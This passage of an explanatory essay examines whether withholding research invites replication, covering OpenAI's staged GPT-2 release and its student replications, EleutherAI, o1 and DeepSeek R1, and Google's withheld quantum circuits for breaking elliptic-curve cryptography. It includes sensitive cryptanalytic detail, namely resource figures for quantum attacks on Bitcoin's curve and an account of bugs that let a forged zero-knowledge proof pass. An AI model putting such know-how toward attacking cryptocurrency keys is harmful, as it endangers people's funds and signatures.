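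Brundage replied that OpenAI had consulted outside experts about the risks and preferred to err on the side of caution, because no one can take back a released model. He said OpenAI had told reporters about the model's failures and hoped they would notice more while testing it, which they did, but "perhaps not to the same extent we imagined". Howard told Axios that OpenAI had done the right thing but communicated it "sub-optimally". Kristian Hammond, a professor at Northwestern University who also ran an AI company, called the decision "amazingly responsible".

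Lowe, who had interned at OpenAI and knew some of the people involved, conceded that outsiders could not know its main motive, but he thought the question mattered less than the critics supposed. Someone on Twitter had praised DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for releasing WaveNet, a model that imitates human speech, without any such drama. Lowe replied that DeepMind had not mentioned the ethical implications in its initial release. He argued that even if greed or hype drove OpenAI, it was raising a problem that the field would eventually have to face.

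OpenAI's later conduct counts somewhat in its favour. It let four outside research groups study the larger versions, published evidence that made its model look less risky, and continued for nine months while many of its peers mocked it. A company that only wanted headlines could have stopped after the first week. But each step kept GPT-2 in the news, and the people who ran the project had careers in AI policy to build.

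OpenAI has since become less sure that the caution was necessary. In a 2025 post on safety, it said it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to the system's apparent power, and linked this to an old belief that advanced AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that Brundage, who had left the company by then, objected. He said that this belief had played no part in the decision and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, discusses a retrospective essay by Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019. Clark compared forecasting AI risks to trading in a market, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. Willison notes that training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 by then.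 These later accounts don't establish whether the warning was sincere, since people can honestly overestimate a risk.

### Attention to the debate and attention to the model

OpenAI hoped that people would discuss how to publish risky research. In the first weeks, according to The Next Web, they mostly argued about exaggerated news coverage instead. The discussion OpenAI wanted took place later, in smaller groups. In March 2019 it organised a dinner with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, where researchers and managers debated whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publication. They did not agree, but one participant, who had recently designed the review process at a major company laboratory, left keen to look into adding such a check. In June OpenAI testified to Congress about synthetic media, including text.

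Other developers also changed their behaviour. Hugging Face, a strong supporter of open-source AI, said in May that it would not release a larger model than OpenAI had. The Israeli company AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's schedule even though it thought people overstated the risk of fake news. "We've changed the press dynamics," Cameron told Shevlane, meaning that companies now had to consider how a risky release would look. Cameron had an interest in saying so, but the behaviour of AI21 and Nvidia supports the claim. Here the publicity seems to have had the opposite of a Streisand effect, reducing the spread of similar models for a while.

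Attention to the capability is harder to trace. OpenAI announced that a larger model trained on more text could write convincing prose, and explained in the accompanying paper how it had built the model. Withholding the model could only add readers and strengthen the impression that it was worth having. Newspaper readers may have believed that GPT-2 was extraordinarily powerful, but few could have trained a copy. Most specialists who could have trained one would have read the paper anyway, and many dismissed the warning as hype. That left a smaller group of capable outsiders who found the secrecy exciting, including at least one student who set out to rebuild the model.

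Attention from people looking for new ways to do harm would matter most for an attention hazard. OpenAI had listed several harmful uses of GPT-2 in its announcement. In November it reported that it had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no evidence that anyone had written code or instructions for doing so, or had misused the model. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The people who discussed spam may have got the idea from the publicity, but they could have got it just as easily from a full release.

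## Did the withholding of GPT-2 cause people to replicate it?

Withholding GPT-2 prompted at least two attempts to replicate it, judging by what the replicators said. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, and Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, students at Brown University, set out to rebuild the largest GPT-2 mainly because OpenAI was withholding it. Leahy's copy was weak, and he never released it. Gokaslan and Cohen released a close match on 22 August 2019, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released the original. Companies and university laboratories trained similar models in the same months, but most had other reasons, and several did not release their largest models.

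### Connor Leahy's copy

Leahy was a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. Shevlane, who interviewed him, reports that Leahy had admired OpenAI but assumed it was now hoarding information out of corporate greed. Leahy called himself a "curious hacker" and thought OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth. "If you make something off limits, you make it more enticing," he said. He expected the mystique to put off established researchers, but it attracted him.

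His other main reason was that Google gave him free computing. He had joined its TensorFlow Research Cloud, which lends researchers Google's AI chips (TPUs), before telling Google what he wanted them for. The chips he received had too little memory for a model of GPT-2's size, and he had "basically given up" when Google's staff emailed to ask how he was getting on. He mentioned GPT-2, and they offered him a far larger system. Leahy valued the computing he used at about $43,000.

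In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Connor Leahy estimated that he had spent around 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money on building the dataset, testing and experiments. He had never used a Transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2, before. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had already published gave him "basically 80%" of what he needed.

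On 6 June 2019 Leahy announced the model in a long essay. He planned to release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was talking to Jack Clark, its policy director, and some of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark told him more about possible misuse than OpenAI had published, drawing on Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the warning seriously but still leaned towards releasing the model.

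Buck Shlegeris changed Leahy's mind about releasing the model. Shlegeris worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. He didn't think GPT-2 itself would do much harm, but he argued that researchers would one day build something truly dangerous, and that the field needed to get used to letting people delay a release. Leahy did not want to become famous as the first person to break that norm, and on 13 June he announced that he would keep the model to himself.

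By then he also knew that it was poor. In *Addendum*, a short note published the same day, he gave its perplexity on three standard tests, where lower scores are better:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download. He had made mistakes in testing it, and OpenAI helped him find out how weak it was. Rowan Zellers, lead author of the fake-news model Grover, thought Leahy had got nearly everything right and mainly needed more data. Leahy believed that he could fix the problems and that someone else could save computing by starting from his model, so withholding it had a practical purpose. The secrecy around GPT-2 had so far led to a serious attempt to replicate it, but not to a usable copy.

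### OpenGPT-2

Gokaslan and Cohen, who had recently finished their master's degrees, released their model two days after OpenAI published the half-size GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), they and their colleagues said they wanted to give others a model to build on. They also argued that OpenAI's strategy only made sense if GPT-2 was hard to copy, and that two students with no experience of language modelling had just copied it. The post's subtitle was "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". Brook (2025) writes in *AI's Robin Hood*, an article in Brown's alumni magazine, that they did it "to prove a point".

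Google again supplied the computing for free. The post put the cost of training the model at about $50,000, but Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project had used $500,000 worth of computing. The pair trained ten versions with different settings and data, and the first was the best. Their post at first included the higher figure, but they removed it after a reader asked whether "you can too" applied only to people with a spare $500,000. Gokaslan thought someone willing to let the training run for more than a month could produce one such model for under $10,000.

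On most of the standard tests, the replica's perplexity was slightly worse than that of the largest GPT-2 and better than that of the half-size version. Miles Brundage of OpenAI told WIRED that, judging by the published figures, the replica seemed slightly less powerful, though no one had had time to test it properly.

Gokaslan and Cohen, unlike Leahy, did not discuss their plans with OpenAI before releasing the model. They had emailed the lead author of the GPT-2 paper and received no answer. WIRED describes the email as an attempt to tell OpenAI about their work, while their own post mentions only that they asked about the model and how to evaluate it. OpenAI said that the researcher "gets a lot of email" and that its policy team had advertised a separate address for such conversations.

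A conversation might not have stopped Gokaslan and Cohen, because they thought their model would add little danger. OpenAI's August report encouraged this view. It indicated that the half-size version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had just released, was about as good at producing fake news articles as the full one.

### Who would have built one anyway?

In August 2019 OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet released a full-size model. OpenAI did not name the groups and said these conversations were difficult because they involved proprietary systems. We therefore don't know why most of them replicated GPT-2, or whether they had started before OpenAI announced that it was withholding the full model.

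More is known about the developers who published papers. For a June 2019 paper on detecting machine-written text, researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters, almost as large as GPT-2. They did not release the model. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. CTRL let users choose the kind of text it wrote, such as posts in the style of Reddit's conspiracy forum. Some researchers had dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because users could not control it in this way.

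The table gives the reasons for building several of these models and a guess at what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-2 in full in February.

| Developer | Main reason for building the model | With a full release in February |
|---|---|---|
| Leahy | Attraction of a forbidden model, plus free computing | Probably no copy |
| Gokaslan and Cohen | Showing that others could replicate GPT-2, and giving them a model to use | Probably no copy |
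| Grover's developers | Studying and detecting machine-written fake news | Probably a similar project, perhaps built on GPT-2 |
| Salesforce | Giving users control over the text | Almost certainly the same |
| Nvidia | Showing how to train huge models on its chips | Almost certainly the same |
| The groups OpenAI did not name | Unknown | Unknown |

The guesses about the students are the most likely to be right, because a full release would have removed their reasons for replicating GPT-2. Leahy wanted to rebuild a model that had been withheld, and Gokaslan and Cohen wanted to show that the policy of withholding it was wrong. The students might still have trained some other large model, since Google was looking for people to do it.

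Google's interest was commercial, according to Gokaslan. Developers have to write training code for a particular kind of chip, and for a while it was much easier to train a model like GPT-2 on Google's TPUs than on Nvidia's chips. Papers about such models advertised the TPUs, and companies that wanted to follow up on the work would have to pay to use them. Leahy, the Brown students, Grover's developers and Salesforce all used Google's cloud. Gokaslan said Google's staff asked him and Cohen to release their model quietly, because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention.

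The withholding therefore motivated the students to replicate GPT-2, but they had the means to do so because of Google and got much of what else they needed from OpenAI itself. OpenAI described in its paper how it had collected web pages by following links that Reddit users had voted for, and it published the code for running the model and for splitting text into the units that the model reads. Gokaslan and Cohen took most of their training code from Grover, whose developers had released it partly because they disagreed with OpenAI. Since OpenAI published its method and withheld only the finished product, the case is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer announced only that it had a result.

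Leahy's guess about established researchers also seems to have been right. Hugging Face trained its own GPT-2 soon after the announcement, but one of its staff told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to release a bigger model than OpenAI had, given how much Hugging Face had borrowed from OpenAI's work. Shevlane notes that companies can block a publication and employ lawyers and public relations staff who worry about risky releases, while universities have much less control over what their researchers publish. OpenAI's announcement may have discouraged some of the people best able to copy GPT-2 from sharing their work, while attracting students who had little experience and nobody to stop them from releasing theirs.

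The students also had to replace the training data, which OpenAI never released. Their substitute, OpenWebText, stayed in use longer than their model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that OpenWebText was the most downloaded of 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face's website from February into April 2023, with a peak of about 1.2 million downloads in a month. Gokaslan said it became a standard "because OpenAI never released the dataset", which is probably true. But if OpenAI had published its own dataset, people would presumably have downloaded that instead, so the download figures don't show that withholding the data made this kind of data spread further.

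### How long the delay lasted

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, an assistant professor at New York University predicted that one person with enough computing power could reproduce it within a month or two. Some of the unnamed groups may have reproduced it that quickly. The public had to wait a little over six months, from 14 February to 22 August, for a model of similar quality.

Shevlane estimates that it took four to seven months before someone with bad intentions could have downloaded a comparable model. The shorter time roughly matches the appearance of Grover at the end of May, and the longer time matches Salesforce's release of CTRL. Zellers vetted the researchers who asked for Grover's largest version by Googling their names, so an impostor might well have got through.

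OpenAI's critics were therefore right that others could copy GPT-2, but wrong if they meant that withholding it made no difference. Training a copy took weeks of work and either money or a sponsor, none of which was needed to run a downloaded model. Most people who might have used GPT-2 for spam could not have trained it themselves, so withholding it did delay them.

Withholding can fail much faster when the weights are already outside the developer's control. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI, a British company, first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days, so nobody had to replicate the model.

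We are less sure whether a public equivalent of GPT-2 would have taken longer than six months if OpenAI had said nothing. Leahy was drawn by the model's mystique and the Brown students wanted to test OpenAI's policy, so neither would have made a copy without the announcement. But OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish something similar soon, and Nvidia and Salesforce had their own reasons to build large models. Silence might therefore have delayed a public equivalent by a few more months, or hardly at all.

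The copies may also have led OpenAI to release the full model sooner. Cameron, the senior OpenAI member whom Shevlane interviewed, admitted that the number of similar models contributed to the decision to release it. The effect was probably small, because OpenAI had said in August, before the Brown release, that it planned to release the full model within a few months.

### What misuse OpenAI found

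OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, says that people on such forums discussed misusing GPT-2 but had little technical understanding and showed no sign of having the resources or plans to act. The discussions had declined by mid-May.

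OpenAI attributes this talk to the media attention that followed the announcement. If so, the announcement created a weak attention hazard. Coverage of a withheld model led some ill-intentioned people to think about using such models, but they lacked the skill to go further and soon lost interest. OpenAI's only evidence for this explanation is the timing, and a full release would also have made news.

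Low-skilled people talking in public are also the easiest to observe. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish them from people with moderate programming skills, who could build spam tools, and from well-funded groups, such as those that work for governments. OpenAI said that well-funded groups were hard to monitor and that it could not devote significant resources to countering them. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, though those experiments may have been harmless. The finding of minimal misuse during those nine months is therefore good evidence about amateurs but poor evidence about professionals.

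Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of OpenAI's four partners, showed that GPT-2 could be misused. They trained versions of it further on extremist writing and got synthetic propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism and two other ideologies. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the Brown replication as a security case under "model theft", although Gokaslan and Cohen stole nothing. The database includes it because a malicious group with the same skills and computing power could have replicated the model before defenders were ready.

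### Did withholding hurt the defenders more?

After releasing the copy, Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. He argued that large language models were the best available tools for recognising text that the same models had written. If he was right, OpenAI had kept the model from people who would have built detectors, while determined attackers could still train a similar one.

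Zellers agreed. Grover's developers had turned their generator into a detector and published the detectors in every size.

Shevlane doubts that studying a dangerous technology always produces a defence. A fake-news detector helps only if websites pay to run it on everything people post and readers care about the result, and language models may eventually write too much like people for any detector to tell the difference. One researcher he interviewed compared arguments like Cohen's to saying that the world would have good defences against nuclear weapons if everyone had had early access to nuclear technology. Zellers conceded that detectors were not a complete answer.

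OpenAI's results give Cohen some support. Its researchers found that detectors worked better when trained on the output of larger models, so access to the largest model, or at least to its output, was useful. But in May 2019 OpenAI had published text generated by all four sizes of GPT-2 for this purpose, so researchers could train a detector without having the weights.

OpenAI's own detector got decent results without using GPT-2's weights. OpenAI built it from RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that Facebook had published and had trained partly on OpenWebText, the students' substitute for OpenAI's data. The detector caught about 95% of the text that the largest GPT-2 wrote, but OpenAI thought a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. A detector that wrongly flagged even 1% of human writing would flag 10,000 of every million genuine posts. Access to the weights might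 have improved detection, but nobody showed that it would have made detection accurate enough.

Cohen's comparison also depends on what counts as replication. Withholding did little to stop well-equipped groups from training a copy, but it did more to keep other people from getting one, and it gave the four partner groups and Grover's developers a few months to study the problem first. Other researchers could have used those months better if OpenAI had shared the weights with them privately, as Grover's developers did with theirs, although each additional recipient would have made a leak more likely.

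### GPT-3 and EleutherAI

OpenAI described GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI again withheld the weights, but this time it sold access through an online interface and gave both commercial and safety reasons.

That July, Leahy co-founded a volunteer group, EleutherAI, with Sid Black and Leo Gao. *Connor Leahy*, a Wikipedia biography, says its initial aim was to replicate GPT-3. A year earlier, Leahy had kept his own model private to support a norm of caution. According to the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*, the group began as a hobby project during the pandemic, and Leahy stressed that people who could do valuable research needed access to such models. His emphasis on access suggests the appeal was partly practical, since researchers who wanted to study the inner workings of a model like GPT-3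 had no other way to get one.

EleutherAI never reached its target. It released a model with 6 billion parameters in June 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. Organisations with much more computing power built models of GPT-3's size. Meta offered one to approved researchers in May 2022, and that July an international collaboration released BLOOM, which hundreds of volunteers had helped to build. Brook reports that the collaboration trained BLOOM on a French government supercomputer and that Gokaslan played a leading role.

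A public equivalent of GPT-2 took six months to appear, and one of GPT-3's size took about two years. EleutherAI announced within weeks that it intended to build the latter, so the delay was not due to a lack of enthusiasm. Huang (2024) studied who builds open versions of closed models and found that access to inputs such as computing power determines which projects people can take on. Those with the strongest reasons to release a model openly tend to have the fewest resources, and open development has relied on a few rich organisations such as Meta. If this is right, withholding a model can make many people want a copy without making one available much sooner.

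### The race to match o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. Before answering a question, o1 wrote out a long chain of reasoning, which greatly improved its results in mathematics and programming. OpenAI showed users only a summary of this reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the rest. It also disclosed that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and that o1 did better when it had longer to think.

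Competitors now knew that the approach worked and roughly what to try. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba showed reasoning models in November 2024. On 20 January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's preview, DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model. R1 performed about as well as o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

The speed is weak evidence that the secrecy backfired, because companies that sell AI models had to respond to an advance as large as o1 whether or not OpenAI displayed o1's reasoning. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had also published the reinforcement learning method that it later used for R1. OpenAI's announcement probably made DeepSeek more confident and may have changed its priorities, but DeepSeek was already working on the problem.

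Hiding o1's reasoning probably made the model harder to imitate. If o1 had shown its full reasoning, competitors could have collected millions of examples and trained their own models to copy them. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn that adversaries can use openness to save years and billions of dollars in building systems like DeepSeek's. On that view, DeepSeek owed more to the openness of American AI than to any provocation from secrecy. Both could have played a part, since an announcement can make a project look worthwhile and published work makes it cheaper.

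### People copy open models too

People also replicate openly published models, which suggests that secrecy is not the main reason for replication. RoBERTa began as Facebook's replication of BERT, which Google had released in full. Facebook's researchers wanted to know which parts of Google's training recipe mattered. The $20 training run that Willison mentioned in 2024 was the engineer Andrej Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2, which anyone had been able to download since the day OpenAI announced it.

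R1 prompted a similar rush to replicate it. Within days of its release, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced part of its behaviour in a small model for about $30. Hugging Face began a public project called Open-R1 to rebuild the training data and code, which DeepSeek had not published. People wanted the data and code because R1 was good, and DeepSeek had made no announcement about the dangers of sharing them.

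Most of this work was therefore done because it was useful, and the number of GPT-2 copies would not by itself show a Streisand effect. Withholding had more influence on which parts people rebuilt than on whether they replicated the model. When a developer releases a model, others replicate it to learn how it works, make it cheaper or improve it, and they can skip whatever they can download. After OpenAI withheld GPT-2, students spent months and Google's money reproducing a file that OpenAI already had. Leahy and the Brown pair are the best evidence that secrecy can motivate people to replicate a model, though only the Brown pair released a comparable one.

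## Why did Google's withheld quantum circuits stay secret for only two months?

Google's quantum circuits stayed secret for only two months because Google had already published the key idea in an earlier paper, and an expert in France saw how to use it. In March 2026, Google announced a way to break a common kind of cryptography on a quantum computer using fewer resources than earlier methods, and withheld the circuit designs. The result concerns quantum computing rather than AI, but Google is also a leading AI developer, and people working with AI agents later built circuits that appear to need far fewer resources than Google's.

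### What Google claimed

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, private messages, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies. Each user has a private key and a public key, and an ordinary computer can't work out the private key from the public one in any reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could do it using Shor's algorithm, which would let its owner forge other people's signatures and spend their bitcoin, but nobody has built one.

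The size of the machine needed depends partly on the circuit, the sequence of elementary operations it carries out. Researchers compare circuits mainly by how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates they use. Logical qubits are error-corrected units of quantum memory, each made of hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are resource-intensive operations whose number largely determines how long the calculation takes.

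*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported two circuits for breaking the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Earlier designs had kept either the qubit count or the gate count low, but not both. The lowest published gate count was about 200 million, in a design that needed roughly twice as many qubits as the new circuits, and the lowest published qubit count was about 1,100, in a design that needed more than 100 billion gates.

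Babbush and colleagues estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate, could run their circuits. If it did half the calculation in advance, it could find a private key about nine minutes after the public key was revealed. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to intercept payments in progress. But Bischoff reported in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* (*Scientific American*) that the record was still just under 100 logical qubits as of July 2026.

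Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found the improvement about a year before he published *The French have the Quantum Circuits* in June 2026 (Gidney, 2026). He explains that he had published similar work before, because people planning a defence need to know what resources an attack would require. This time he met resistance. He thinks it unlikely that a quantum computer able to break cryptography will exist within a few years, but puts the chance above 10%, and some companies might not replace their cryptography in time. As a compromise, Google decided to publish the resource requirements with a zero-knowledge proof that it had circuits that met them. Gidney admits that he was easy to persuade because he had always wanted to publish such a proof.

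Google publicly presented the decision as responsible disclosure, the practice of giving people time to fix a security flaw before publishing the details. Babbush and colleagues argued that people who overestimate the computing resources an attack needs may put off defending themselves, so the estimates had to be public. They also wanted to support the numbers with evidence, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on confidence and unsupported alarm could itself do damage. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that Google had discussed the matter with the US government, and they urged other research teams to disclose in the same way.

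### Proving that a circuit exists without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets people check that a claim is true without learning anything else about it. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security company Trail of Bits, gives a simple example. Someone runs a public program that adds two private numbers, then produces a proof that the program ran correctly and returned 5. Anyone can check the proof, but they can't use it to find out whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

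The earliest zero-knowledge proofs required the two parties to exchange messages. Cryptographers later found ways to fit the whole proof in one short message, as Quanta Magazine's *How to Prove You Know a Secret Without Giving It Away* (2022) recounts. In 2016 physicists showed how a country could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince inspectors that a nuclear warhead was active or inactive without revealing its design.

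Google's private input was a circuit for point addition, the step that takes up most of Shor's algorithm on an elliptic curve. A full attack repeats this step 28 times, so the resources it needs determine the resources the whole attack needs. Google's public program simulated the secret circuit on 9,024 inputs, checked every answer, and counted the qubits and Toffoli gates. An ordinary computer can do this because Google used a restricted type of circuit that is easy to simulate. Separate software then turned the run into a proof that anyone could check.

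A dishonest developer might try to choose inputs on which a faulty circuit works. To prevent this, the program calculated the test inputs from a digital fingerprint of the circuit, so any change to the circuit also changed the inputs. A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of 0.99^9,024, or about 1 in 2^131. A circuit that failed much more rarely could still pass, but Shor's algorithm tolerates rare failures.

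Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that their proof revealed two general facts about the design, neither of which would surprise a specialist. They also published the exact limits on qubits and gates, and showed how the resource requirements grew with the length of the key. Google left much less room for doubt than OpenAI had in 2019, when researchers could dismiss its warning about GPT-2 as hype. Google's rivals therefore had unusually good existence information, since they knew that a better circuit was possible and how much better.

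Some specialists were unimpressed. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, posted on 2 April, Simon (2026) asked a post-quantum cryptography mailing list whether anyone had reviewed the claim. Marcel Tiepelt replied that the numbers were "not so surprising" and guessed that Google had used optimisations like those in an openly published 2025 paper on breaking RSA, another widely used cryptosystem. Jeffrey Burdges, who said it was not his field, saw no need for secrecy because government-backed hackers could hire people to reproduce the work. He called the proof "a cute way to generate buzz" and gain time to finish other papers.

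The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had heard about Google's plan in advance, and it reminded him of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the result. Aaronson reports in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that the security experts he most respected rejected the comparison. They told him that their field had decades of experience with this question and that the answer was to publish. He also doubted that secrecy would help much, since other groups might soon find a smaller circuit once they knew one existed.

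### The forged proof

On 17 April Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to beat both of Google's circuits. It passed Google's own checks while reporting 1,164 qubits and an absurd total of zero Toffoli gates. Keegan Ryan, who led the work, had found bugs in Google's program rather than a better circuit. One bug let him label operations so that the program ran them without counting them. Another let a circuit erase information in a way a real quantum circuit can't. Without these tricks his circuit would have needed almost 6 million Toffoli gates, and it wouldn't have run on a quantum computer anyway.

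Google fixed the program, and the forgery did not affect Google's scientific claims or reveal anything about the hidden circuits. But for more than two weeks, nobody could have told a genuine proof from a forged one by checking it, so people who believed Google were relying on the authors' reputations more than they realised. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but shift it from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and the people who write the proof software.

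Ryan found the bugs because Google had published its simulator and good instructions for using it. Trail of Bits cites this as an argument for open publication, and adds that a proof can show people that they need to upgrade but can't replace the technical details some defenders need.

### Two months or a few days?

On 1 June Gidney congratulated André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, on being the first to match Google's circuits. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes two designs that need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher published the code as well as the paper. He declined to debate Google's reasons for secrecy, and said only that he was following earlier researchers who had made their results fully reproducible.

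Schrottenloher took his main idea from a paper by Google researchers about a different quantum algorithm, Decoded Quantum Interferometry. The paper explained how to multiply using fewer qubits, and multiplication is the most resource-intensive part of point addition. Gidney says his team knew that anyone who read its earlier papers could make the connection, and did not expect the secret to last the year.

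| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around June 2025 | Gidney finds the cheaper circuits |
| October 2025 | Google publishes the key idea in a paper on another algorithm |
| 31 March 2026 | Google announces the circuits and withholds them |
| 17 April 2026 | Trail of Bits publishes a forged proof |
| 30 May 2026 | The ECDSA.Fail contest begins |
| 1 June 2026 | Gidney announces that Schrottenloher has matched the circuits |

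*Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) gives the October date. Gidney puts the earlier paper four months before the March announcement, which would be slightly later than October. Ivezic, a quantum security consultant, counts 63 days between the announcement and the match.

These dates don't support Bischoff's claim that Google's algorithm remained secret for "only a few days". In the first few days, specialists guessed at the method, but nobody published circuits that matched Google's. The forged proof appeared after two and a half weeks and disclosed nothing about the design. Including the time before the announcement, Google kept the circuits to itself for about a year.

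Schrottenloher's work also went beyond what Google had hidden. He described new arithmetic shortcuts that he thought might help with other quantum attacks, and gave a version of the circuits that needs more computing resources but works for any curve of the same general type. Google can't have wanted either to spread, but anyone who rebuilds a withheld result can also extend it.

### More than 100 people and their AI agents

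Two days before Gidney's post, the company Eigen Labs had started a public contest to design the most efficient circuit for point addition. Participants sent in circuits, a program tested and scored them, and successful entries became public so others could build on them. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates, and lower was better.

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender et al., 2026) reports that more than 100 participants made over 400 successful submissions in about eight weeks. AI agents, including Claude Code and Codex, did most of the work. They suggested changes, wrote and tested the code, and recorded what had failed. People chose the goals, noticed when an agent was stuck and supplied ideas from other research. By 26 July, participants had cut the score from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion, compared with 2.993 billion for the better of Google's two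 circuits.

Long and colleagues caution against reading this as a clear win by a factor of two, because the contest problem was easier than the one in the full attack. A point-addition circuit adds one point on the curve to another. In the contest, one of the points was an ordinary known value, but in the full attack it has to be selected from a table while the machine is in a combination of many states at once. The team adapted its best circuit to do this as well, and the adapted version still beat Google's published limits by about a third.

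| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates (millions) | Score (billions) | Selects the point as the full attack requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 | 2.99 | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,462 | 2.06 | 3.01 | Yes |
| Contest, best on 26 July | 1,151 | 1.30 | 1.50 | No |
| Contest, adapted version | 1,162 | 1.68 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Contest, after 26 July | 1,321 | 0.95 | 1.26 | No |

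Google's figures are upper limits, so its actual circuits may be somewhat better than the table suggests. Reliability also complicates the comparison. Contestants could keep making harmless changes to a circuit until the program happened to test it on inputs where it never failed. The best July circuit passed the official test but gave wrong answers on 0.19% of 100,000 other inputs. Over the 28 additions in a full attack, that could add up to a failure rate of about 5%. An attacker could run the attack again, so the extra computing would be small, but nobody has yet tested a complete attack circuit built from these parts.

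The contest doesn't show that AI agents could have uncovered Google's secret by themselves. Before anyone used the key idea, contestants had cut the number of qubits from 2,715 to about 2,000 by improving their original method, but this was still far more than Google needed. Entries used the idea only after Schrottenloher had explained how to apply it. The agents then adopted it quickly, and the number fell below 1,200.

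This was hardly a fair test of the agents, because Schrottenloher's paper came out only days after the contest began. Few people had joined by then, and they had not yet built good tools for searching the research literature. Later results suggest that agents can do more than refine existing designs. After July, one participant's agents helped combine two earlier ideas into a new structure that needed fewer than a million Toffoli gates. In October, Ivezic's *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (2026) described a circuit that stays within Google's published limit on gates and uses 893 qubits, compared with 1,175 for the smaller of Google's two circuits.

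*Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny et al., 2026) went further in the same direction. The team, from Harvard and Anthropic, had language models propose circuits for eight tasks and used a separate program to check and score them. In seven tasks, the models found circuits that needed fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best known ones. The eighth task was modular inversion, the most resource-intensive step in many published elliptic-curve attacks. For this task, the search produced a new design that made a previously impractical method work.

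Agents do well at this kind of problem because a computer can score each attempt reliably and with little computation. To prove that its circuits existed, Google had to define exactly what a successful circuit must do and publish a program that tested for it. The contest's evaluator followed the same testing method. A developer that only claimed to have a better circuit would have given its rivals much less to work with.

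### Gidney's case against announcing a secret

Gidney now thinks Google should have published the circuits. He has three objections to announcing a result with a zero-knowledge proof: it causes a Streisand effect, it reveals that a solution exists, and it shows criminals and governments whom to threaten. His opinion matters because he designed the circuits and took part in the experiment, but some of these objections have better evidence than others.

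#### The Streisand effect

Gidney argues that saying you have a solution but won't share it is a great way to attract attention. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thinks wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by 100. He cites the contest as an example and calls it a direct consequence of Google's paper.

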